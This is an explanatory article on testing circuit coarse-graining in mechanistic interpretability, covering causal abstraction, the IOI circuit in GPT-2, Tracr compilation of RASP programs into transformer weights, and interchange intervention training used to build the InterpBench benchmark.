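# Testing circuit coarse-graining on transformers whose algorithm is known

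## What does it mean to coarse-grain a circuit, and why test it on a model whose algorithm is known?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the procedure inside it. Researchers usually study transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They can record and change every number inside a transformer, but they lack a description short enough to understand. One way to get such a description is coarse-graining, which means merging many low-level parts of the network into a few higher-level variables, each with a stated meaning.

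A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Two types of component update this vector. An attention head computes weights for the current and earlier positions, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their residual streams to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block passes the vector at a single position through a layer of simple nonlinear units and adds the result back. Because components only add to the residual stream, its final state is the sum of its starting value and all their outputs (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Researchers can therefore treat the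 network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output is part of a later component's input.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers check a circuit by knocking out the rest of the network, for instance by replacing each outside component's output with its average, and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

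The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. A short procedure would solve the task by collecting the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left.

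Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from John, so that they copy Mary to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the regular ones are disabled.

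A circuit of 26 heads is small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the same task in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. An earlier version of the method returned 688 nodes and 7,086 edges on average. The refined version cut this to 87 nodes and 215 edges, which is still a lot to keep in mind at once. Some researchers work at a finer level than components, with features, which are learned patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable in the text. These graphs can have about 585 features even after pruning, and annotating one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). In that paper's 15 hand-annotated comparison graphs, people had sorted about 34 features into six or seven groups and left out the rest.

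Those groupings depend on judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ADAG* that nobody had settled what makes a good group, because people had always done the grouping by hand.

### Grouping the parts and translating their values

A coarse-graining involves two choices, and either can be wrong. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) write both as maps in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. A grouping map assigns each low-level part to exactly one high-level variable, or to a dummy class if the explanation leaves that part out. For each high-level variable, a value map converts the state of its parts into a value of that variable. Together, these maps form the alignment map. The high-level model is the short algorithm, with its variables and the rules that link them.

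The IOI circuit shows why the value map needs its own check. Suppose a researcher groups the duplicate token heads with the induction heads and labels the group "which name is repeated". The grouping is sensible, but the label is wrong because the heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared and hardly anything about which name it was. Wang and colleagues found this with what amounts to an interchange intervention (often called activation patching), which runs a model on one input, the base, while setting chosen internal values to what they would be on another input, the source. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed the position information, the model's preference for the right name fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place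 produced less than 8% of that fall.

Causal abstraction turns this kind of check into a general requirement. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model correctly predict the effect of matching interventions on the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state it as an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

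Here L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the high-level model, and ω does the same for interventions. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and then translating its state. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model with it. The two results must be equal for every intervention that the alignment map covers.

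Geiger and colleagues also show that any alignment map breaks down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Their illustration is a tiny network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units, where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). We can drop y₃ so that the output uses x₁ + x₂ directly. We can then merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and merge that variable's values until only two remain, "the first number is larger" and "the second number is larger". The result is a very readable algorithm that decides which number is larger and returns it.

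This algorithm agrees with the network on every ordinary input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a causal abstraction, but an interchange intervention on the merged variable contradicts that. Suppose the base input is 5 and 2 and the source input is 1 and 9. On the source, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 8. With those values put into the base run, the network returns ½(0 + 8 + 7), or 7.5. The high-level model, with its variable set to "the second number is larger", returns 2. The value map is wrong because the output depends only on the sum of y₁ and y₂, which is the size of the gap between the two numbers. If the merged variable stands for the gap, and the high-level model adds the gap to the sum of the inputs and halves the result, it also returns 7.5 and will match the network on any other swap of this kind. Both algorithms return the larger number, so testing on ordinary inputs could not have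 shown which one describes this network.

The dummy class deserves similar suspicion. In the small network, y₃ affects the output, and one can drop it only because it relays x₁ + x₂ unchanged. Circuit researchers usually go further and say that the parts they leave out have no effect on the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues call this a strong empirical claim that researchers have to test by intervening on those parts. They add that most existing measures of causal abstraction take the researcher's list of omitted parts as given.

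### Why trained language models have no answer key

The tiny network was easy to check because its formula was written out. A language model gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them little by little to improve the predictions, and nobody chooses or writes down the resulting algorithm. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *INTERPBENCH* that this also makes it hard to test procedures for checking circuits. To trust such a procedure, one must first see it tell true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits are unknown for the models people care about.

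For years researchers have settled for testing their methods against circuits that people found by hand, especially the IOI circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an automatic circuit-finding method, and scored it against the IOI circuit as "ground truth". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field and still uses its heads to check that six algorithms find the right components. *S^3martCirc* (2026) measures the percentage of the IOI circuit's nodes that each method recovers.

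Wang and colleagues had been more careful about their own result. They measured performance by the gap between the logits of the two names, and the circuit alone kept 87% of it. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, in which case knocking out the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should reduce the gap about equally in both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56. They did not analyse the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

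Later work has added to the doubts:

- Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that knocking out all 144 heads hurts performance less than knocking out the circuit's 26, so the heads outside the circuit are not inert.
- *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that on some IOI sentences, including ones with romantic settings, the circuit's output is very different from the full model's.
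- Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses distinctly different circuits depending on which name comes first, which makes a single IOI circuit look like a blend.
- The labels that people give to heads can be shaky too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a "previous token head" from an IOI circuit in another model, Pythia-160M. On 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

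Papers disagree even on the size of the IOI circuit, which has 1,041 edges in the ACDC work and 963 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Geng and colleagues use the term "reference circuits" and do not assume that a published circuit must be better than its rivals, which seems right. The IOI circuit is careful work, but if an automatic method disagrees with it, the method may have made a mistake or found something the researchers missed, and an overlap score cannot show which.

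### Models that come with an answer

The solution is to test the methods on a system whose design is already known. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from neuroscience. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the field's standard tools to a microprocessor, which engineers had designed in modules and which could be observed in full, but the tools failed to recover its organisation. Researchers have three ways to get a transformer about which something is known, and they differ in what is known.

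One way to get a transformer whose algorithm is known is to compile a program directly into its weights, as the Tracr compiler does. The experimenter then knows which component computes each variable and how the residual stream stores it. But compiled models may not resemble trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that it has no superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of patching one component can also depend on what the others are doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues looked for such interactions in 129 Tracr programs and found essentially none in 99 of them. A method that examines components one at a time could therefore do well on compiled models and badly on trained ones.

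Another way is to choose an algorithm, decide which components should carry each of its variables, and train a transformer until it behaves as the algorithm would under interchange interventions. InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, was built this way, using a strict form of the training (SIIT) that also penalises the remaining components for affecting the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. The ground truth is a little less certain, because it rests on tests over sampled inputs rather than on construction. Gupta and colleagues point out that the unused components stay constant on inputs from the task but not necessarily on others, and that they can still make a fixed contribution to the output. The layout is also artificial, since the experimenters assigned the algorithm's attention heads to randomly chosen heads in the matching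 layer. It therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent alone would arrange the same algorithm in a similar way.

The remaining option is to train a transformer normally on data from a known process. *Patterning* (2026) uses 30 small transformers trained to classify sequences of brackets by a known rule. The experimenter knows the rule behind the data, but the network may have learned a different rule that fits the same examples. The 30 models illustrate this risk because they differ in how accurately they classify sequences unlike those in training. The same difficulty arises when testing explanation methods outside language modelling. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score how much each input mattered, argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the model is handcrafted too. For a normally trained model, the rule behind the data is a good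 first guess at a high-level model, but it has to pass the same intervention tests as any other guess.

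## How is a program compiled into transformer weights?

Compiling a program into a transformer requires a programming language that contains only operations a transformer can perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They used it to work out how many layers and attention heads a task needs, but considered producing actual weights beyond the scope of their work. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then introduced a compiler, Tracr, in the paper *Tracr*. It turns a RASP program into weights without training.

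### The language

The basic object in RASP is the sequence operation, or s-op, a function that takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built in. On the input 3, 1, 2, `tokens` returns 3, 1, 2 and `indices` returns the positions, 0, 1, 2. An s-op corresponds to information that the residual stream stores at every position.

Elementwise operations make new s-ops from values at the same position. For example, `indices + 1` returns 1, 2, 3. An MLP block performs these operations, since it also handles one position at a time. Weiss and colleagues allow any elementwise function, reasoning that a large enough MLP can approximate practically all of them.

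Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. `select` takes two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and a yes-or-no condition. It compares every key with every query and returns a grid called a selector, which has a row for each query position and a column for each key position, and marks the pairs that meet the condition. The selector corresponds to the head's attention pattern. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each row, averages the s-op's values at the marked positions. If each row of a selector marks its own position and all earlier ones, aggregating 10, 20, 30 with it gives 10, 15, 20.

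A further function, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions in each row. Weiss and colleagues built it out of the other operations.

RASP has no loops that run for longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The original version of RASP lets a head attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which heads in GPT-style language models cannot do. Tracr can compile either kind of model. The sorting program below needs heads that attend to later positions, but the counting program after it works with or without them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) later adapted RASP to predict which tasks a trained transformer can extend to longer inputs.

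### Sorting three numbers by hand

Here is a program that sorts a list of different numbers. It follows the version in DeepMind's published code, in simplified notation:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
matches    = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sort       = aggregate(matches, tokens)
```

The idea is to count, for each number, how many numbers in the list are smaller. Since positions start at 0, that count is also the number's place in the sorted list. On the input 3, 1, 2, the first two lines give:

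| Query | Is 3 smaller? | Is 1 smaller? | Is 2 smaller? | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |

The target positions are therefore 2, 0, 1. The third line matches each position with the token whose target is that position. It matches position 0 with the 1, position 1 with the 2 and position 2 with the 3. The last line copies each token to its matched position, and the output is 1, 2, 3.

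The listing printed by Lindner and colleagues has `<=` in the first line where the code has `<`. With `<=`, each number's count includes the number itself, so the target positions become 3, 1, 2. No token has target 0, and a list of three has no position 3, so the output is an empty slot followed by 1 and 2, and the 3 is lost. Tracr puts an extra token at the start of every input, but it numbers positions from the first real token, so the listing is still off by one.

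The `<=` looks like a mistake. In the text beside it, Lindner and colleagues describe counting the tokens that are smaller, and the sorting program in *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs, also uses the strict comparison. The program is supposed to provide the correct algorithm to test against, so anyone who copied the printed version as their high-level model would start with the wrong one.

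### From program to weights in six steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with arrows to the operations that use its result. In the sorting program, `tokens` and `indices` are the sources and `sort` is the end point.

Next, Tracr works out which values each s-op could take. This set is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. By default, Tracr stores the s-op in a categorical encoding, which has one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. A numerical encoding instead stores the number itself in a single dimension. The inferred sets are sometimes larger than necessary. For a selector's width, Tracr includes every whole number from 0 to the maximum length. But in a list of three different numbers, no number has three smaller ones, so one of the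 four dimensions for `target_pos` is 0 on every such list.

In the third step, Tracr translates each node independently into a block of the network. Elementwise operations become MLPs. If the inputs and outputs are categorical, the MLP is a lookup table. If they are numerical, the MLP's first layer sorts the input into narrow buckets and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket.

A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head, which Tracr describes with two matrices. One gives a score to each pair of query and key, and the other determines what the head copies and where it writes the result. For the first selector in the sorting program, with a vocabulary of 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

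| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the "smaller than" relation written out for the whole vocabulary, whatever the input. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, and the head applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The selected tokens get practically equal weights, and the others get practically none.

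In some rows, such as the row for query 1, no token is selected. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so equal scores would spread attention over the whole input. Tracr therefore requires a start token and gives it a score of ½ (before the multiplication), below that of any selected token but above that of any unselected one. The head then attends to the start token only when no other token is selected.

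Tracr treats `selector_width` as a single operation and translates it into a head followed by an MLP. In this head the start token gets a full score of 1, so it shares the weight equally with the selected tokens. The head copies a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. If the selector marks *w* tokens, the output is

x = 1 / (1 + w)

For the input 3, 1, 2, the head writes 1/3, 1 and 1/2. The MLP then computes 1/x − 1, which gives 2, 0 and 1, the target positions given earlier. It also removes what the head wrote at the start token.

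The fourth step assigns blocks to layers. A transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers, and each block has to come after everything it depends on. Tracr finds the longest path from the input to each node, then uses heuristics to combine layers where possible. The arrangement is always correct but sometimes deeper than necessary. The sorting program takes four layers. The first attention layer and the first MLP count the smaller tokens, the second attention layer moves each token into place, and the second MLP does nothing.

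In the fifth step, Tracr gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. In practice, Tracr reserves a separate set of dimensions for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses that variable. In an example from DeepMind's documentation, one node writes to the first five entries of the vector and the next node writes to the following five.

Up to this point, Tracr represents the model in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension has a name. The final step turns the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices. Tracr combines the blocks that share a layer, splits each head's two matrices into the usual four (query, key, value and output), and adjusts their shapes to fit a standard transformer implementation.

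### What the compiler makes known

A second program, `frac_prevs`, is small enough to describe completely. At each position it computes the fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, that are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model that Lindner and colleagues examined has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the tokens, their positions, and a few extras such as a dimension that always contains 1. Only two hold anything the model computes, namely `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The layers divide the work like this:

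| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing |
| MLP 1 | writes 1 to `is_x` wherever the token is x |
| Attention 2 | averages `is_x` over the positions so far and writes the result to `frac_prevs` |
| MLP 2 | nothing |

The two idle layers are there because Tracr's models always start with attention and always pair an attention layer with an MLP.

So the experimenter knows what every dimension represents, what every head and MLP does, and which blocks do nothing. This determines the whole alignment map. The grouping map assigns MLP 1 to `is_x`, the working head in Attention 2 to `frac_prevs`, and the layers known to be idle to the dummy class. The value map reads a number off the right dimension or, for a categorical variable like `target_pos`, checks which dimension holds the 1.

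However, the labels only cover values defined at compile time. If researchers knock out a component by replacing its output with an average, a categorical variable can end up as a mixture, such as 0.3 in one dimension and 0.7 in another, which doesn't correspond to any value in the program. An interchange intervention avoids this problem for a variable like `target_pos` because the replacement is always a value the variable can take.

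### The choice of variables is still a convention

Knowing everything about the network does not determine how many variables a description of it should have. The clearest example is the width of a selector, which the sorting model computes with a head and an MLP. This computation can be described with one variable, `target_pos`, or with two, the reciprocal 1/(1 + w) that the head computes and the count that the MLP converts it into. Tracr's labels also support the two-variable description, since Tracr reserves space in the residual stream for every component's output, including the reciprocal.

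An interchange intervention cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Suppose the base is 3, 1, 2 and the source is 1, 2, 3. On the source, the head writes 1, 1/2, 1/3. If we put those values into the base run, the MLP converts them into the target positions 0, 1, 2, so each token of the base stays where it was and the output is 3, 1, 2. The output is the same if we replace the MLP's output with the source's target positions, or replace both outputs together. Both descriptions predict this output correctly, and they will make the same prediction for any other swap of this kind because the reciprocal and the count carry the same information.

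The program text also doesn't determine whether counting is one step or several, because that depends on what the language's designers chose to call a step. Weiss and colleagues define `selector_width` in terms of simpler operations, using one selector if the input has a start token and two if it does not. Lindner and colleagues made it a basic operation in their version of the language, mainly because that was more efficient.

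Lindner and colleagues point out that `is_x` contains essentially the same information as the input dimension for the token x. A high-level model could leave out `is_x` and compute the output directly as the fraction of tokens so far that are x. This description is shorter and gives the correct output, but it can't be used to predict what happens if someone intervenes on MLP 1. Whether `is_x` belongs in the high-level model therefore depends on which interventions the model is meant to cover.

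Sometimes one component of the network holds several variables of the program. `pair_balance` computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. This takes two copies of the counting program, which Tracr runs in the same layers, so MLP 1 writes two indicators, one for each type of bracket. A researcher who treats the whole MLP block as one component will merge these two variables, but will find both by looking at individual dimensions.

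Compilation can also remove steps. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one, so a program variable between them may not exist anywhere in the network. One *TracrBench* program marks which tokens are prime numbers by applying a Python function to each of them. Tracr runs that function during compilation, once for every token in the vocabulary, and stores the answers in a lookup table. The network therefore performs none of the function's steps for testing primes, such as checking for divisors.

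For these reasons, the best ground truth for a compiled model is the graph that Tracr built, not the program as its author wrote it. Whoever designs a test must still choose which level of detail counts as correct. If the answer key lists only `target_pos`, a method that reports the reciprocal as a separate variable will lose points even though its description is just as accurate.

### What Tracr cannot compile

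Tracr's compiled models omit layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before a component reads it. Rescaling would make each component's input depend on the overall size of the vector, and so on everything else written to it, which would interfere with variables that are meant to stay separate.

The queries and keys of a head have to be categorical. If a program compares numbers, as the sorting program does, each possible number needs its own dimension, so the number of dimensions grows with the vocabulary and the input length. A head can average numerical values, but it can copy a categorical value only if it attends to a single token at a time, because the average of two different categorical values is not a valid value. Tracr does not catch every violation of this rule, so it's worth comparing a compiled model's outputs with its program's on some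 inputs before relying on the model as ground truth.

Tracr also rules out most combinations of selectors. Weiss and colleagues have a sorting program that copes with repeated numbers by marking a token if it is smaller, or if it is equal and comes earlier. An attention head has no general way to express this "or". Suppose we add the scores of two selectors. A token that both of them mark gets 2, a token that only one of them marks gets 1, and the rest get 0. After Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, softmax gives practically all the weight to the tokens with 2, although "or" requires equal weight for the tokens with 1. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores would help, except for very restricted selectors, when the two selectors read from separate parts of the residual stream. ("And" is possible, because there only the tokens with 2 should count.)

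A programmer can get around this by creating variables that stand for pairs of values. But a pair of variables with ten values each needs 100 dimensions, and an additional MLP has to compute it. For sorting, DeepMind's code uses a trick that takes fewer resources. It adds to each number a small fraction that grows with the number's position, so that no two are equal. With a maximum length of 5, the list 2, 4, 1, 2 becomes 2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6, which the original program can then sort. The result is 1, 2, 2, 4, but the high-level model now has an extra step that is needed only because of the compiler.

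Other restrictions come from RASP itself. A selector can only mark a token or ignore it, whereas an attention head in a trained model can give every token a different weight. A RASP program returns a single value at each position, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which make the right answer less likely, have no natural counterpart in RASP.

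The weights are mostly zero because each block reads from only a few dimensions and writes to only a few others. Every variable lies along its own axes, so one can often understand the model by looking at individual entries of the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single entries, which would keep interpretability methods from relying on this alignment. They also tried compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions with gradient descent, which makes the models more realistic but means the labels may no longer be accurate.

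### Later compilers and a supply of programs

*ALTA* (2024) describes a newer language with its own compiler and an interpreter that runs programs symbolically, so a user can compare a program's result with that of the compiled transformer. ALTA's models reuse the same weights in every layer, and the number of layers can depend on the input, which allows the kind of repeated steps that RASP leaves out. ALTA has limited support for numerical computation and, like RASP, cannot output probabilities. According to the overview of such languages in *Tracr-Injection* (2025), another language, PSL, is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation.

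Tests of interpretability methods are often limited by how few programs are available to compile. A benchmark needs many different algorithms, and writing them in RASP takes practice because even sorting has to be done in an unfamiliar way. To create *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer had the language model GPT-4 write the programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the collection contains 121 of them. Programs can also be generated randomly. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used this method to produce training data for a model that recovers RASP code from compiled weights.

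Such a collection can contain many programs without being very varied. The prime-number program, for example, has many lines of Python but only one RASP operation, and it compiles to a single lookup table with no intermediate variables to find. *TracrBench* accordingly estimates how hard a program is to write from its number of RASP functions rather than its length. This count is also a reasonable first guide to how much structure a grouping method could recover from the compiled model.

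## How can a model be trained to carry out a chosen algorithm?

Tracr fully specifies the algorithm each of its models runs, but the models differ clearly from trained networks. Gupta and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the task of `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of x's so far, and found that its weights had a very different distribution from the compiled ones, which are nearly all zero. This matters for testing because circuit-finding methods have settings, such as how weak a connection must be before the method drops it, and settings that suit matrices of mostly zeros may not suit dense ones. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce the weights by gradient descent while still knowing which algorithm the model runs.

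### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues changed as little as possible. They kept the compiled model and learned a single matrix, W, that squeezes its residual stream from D dimensions into a smaller number, d. Each component's output passes through W on its way into the stream, and each component reads the stream through the transpose of W, which expands it to D dimensions again. All other weights stay frozen. Training looks for the W that minimises this loss, averaged over inputs x:

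error(f(x), f_W(x)) + Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − h_{W,i}(x))²

Here f(x) and f_W(x) are the outputs of the compiled and compressed models, and hᵢ(x) and h_{W,i}(x) are the outputs of their i-th layers. The first term is small if the compressed model gives the right answer, and the second is small if it computes that answer through the same intermediate steps as the compiled model.

The `frac_prevs` model could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse at its task. Lindner and colleagues examined its features at 8 dimensions. The three that the computation depends on (the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions, while the features for the other letters disappeared. The position features were in superposition, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. The token x and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, as one might expect, since they carry the same information.

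For the sorting program, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The difference came from `target_pos`. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each target position, whereas the compressed one seems to store the position as a number in a single dimension. The compressed model still has the variable, but the value map in the answer key no longer fits it.

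Compression also leaves the idle parts of a compiled model idle. It changes only W, so a layer whose own weights are all zero still writes nothing to the stream. A circuit-finding method could rule out such a layer just by detecting that it writes nothing.

### Training with interchange interventions

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains all the weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, took the interchange intervention, until then a way to test a finished network, and used it as a training signal. The experimenter chooses a high-level model and decides which parts of the network should hold each variable. A training step then goes like this:

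1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, with one variable set to the value it has on the source. The result is the target.
3. Run the network on the base, with the parts assigned to that variable set to the values they have on the source.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target.

If swap(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of M on base b when V takes its value from source s, the loss is

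Σ error(swap(H, b, s, V), swap(L, b, s, Π(V)))

summed over pairs of inputs. As before, H is the high-level model and L is the network. Π(V) is the set of network parts assigned to V.

A tiny network shows why ordinary training isn't enough. It computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, using two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct on all four possible inputs. The high-level model stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, and the experimenter assigns these to h₁ and h₂. When the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0) and h₁ is swapped, the high-level model has a 1 in both variables and returns "true". But the network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and returns "false".

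The two disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. No ordinary input produces this combination of hidden values, so ordinary training never corrects it. A single IIT update corrects it by raising the main weight in each hidden unit by about 0.05 and lowering the threshold slightly. The two then agree on all 32 swaps.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions on one of its variables at a time. Zero loss isn't necessary, though. The small network still has some loss after the update because its output is a number that could be further from the threshold. Larger networks have too many pairs to try, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample.

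Geiger and colleagues found the same gap between right answers and the right algorithm when they trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge how two sentences are logically related. Adding recombined examples to the training data gave excellent accuracy but very low IIA, while IIT brought both close to 100%. Training worked almost perfectly when they assigned the variable to the sixth layer or later, and less well in the first few layers. Gradient descent therefore won't necessarily implement an algorithm wherever in the network the experimenter assigns it.

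### The components that IIT never touches

IIT only intervenes on parts that the experimenter has assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that node holds 3x, the other two hold x and −x, and the network adds all three and then adds 2. The extra nodes cancel, so the answer is always right. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the possible swaps are:

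| Node swapped | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 3x (in the circuit) | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14 | 14 |
| x (outside) | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 | 5 |
| −x (outside) | 3 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 2 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first swap in the circuit, and the network passes. But the other two nodes matter, although the answer key lists them as irrelevant. In a larger network, components outside the circuit could take over part of the real computation in the same way.

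Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for this:

Σ error(y_b, swap(L, b, s, U))

U is a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the correct answer for the base. In the example, swapping the node that holds x gives 8 when the answer should be 5, a squared error of 9. Training reduces this error by making the output depend less on that node. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's output without any intervention to the correct answer.

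The original version of SIIT swaps one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that a network could get around this by keeping the same information in two outside heads and relying on whichever one was left alone. They instead give each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped. These random subsets can also catch a fault that swapping every outside component at once would miss. In the 3x + 2 network, swapping both extra nodes gives 3 + 4 − 4 + 2 = 5, which hides the problem.

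Swapping values between inputs cannot detect an outside component that always writes the same value. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 as 3x + 7 − 5, and one node always holds the 7. Swapping in that node's value from another input replaces 7 with 7, so the output doesn't change.

### Building InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench from 85 RASP programs and one simplified version of the IOI circuit. They had GPT-4 write 26 programs and took the other 59 from *TracrBench*. The high-level model is the compiled Tracr transformer, so its variables are the outputs of whole attention heads and MLPs. The network to be trained has the same layers but up to four heads in each, where Tracr usually needs one or two. This leaves some heads outside the circuit, and a circuit-finding method has to distinguish them from the heads inside it.

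Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main program models on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, until both IIA and strict accuracy reached 100% on separate validation inputs. Strict accuracy is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. The 69 program models they added later use the random subsets, and many finished just short of the target. For example, the one that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92% IIA and 99.62% strict accuracy.

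The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and its high-level model reduces the published circuit to three steps: duplicate token detection, S-inhibition and name moving. Each step corresponds to an entire layer, so the answer key doesn't show which head performs it. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark of interpretability methods, includes a model of the same size trained in much the same way. Training that model took 70 hours on a more powerful processor.

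SIIT determines less of the alignment map than compilation does. It fixes which component holds each variable, but not how the component encodes the variable's values. Gupta and colleagues note that it doesn't even fix whether an attention head performs its function through where it attends or through what it copies. We can still find which value a component holds on a given input by running the compiled model on that input. But if a method identifies a direction as the one storing a variable, there is no ground-truth direction to compare it with.

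The circuits are also very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled 163 components across 84 of the program models, an average of 1.94 per circuit. The circuits range from one component to ten. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that one of the 84 models was defective and that 48 others had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept, which leaves 35. A collection like this can test whether a method finds the right components, but it offers few chances to test whether the method groups them correctly, because a circuit of one or two components leaves little to merge.

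### Do the trained models follow their circuits?

Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping each component changes the output. In the 16 main SIIT models and the IOI model, no component outside the circuit changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most never did. In models trained on the same tasks with IIT alone, some outside components had large effects. This is good evidence that the strictness loss works as intended.

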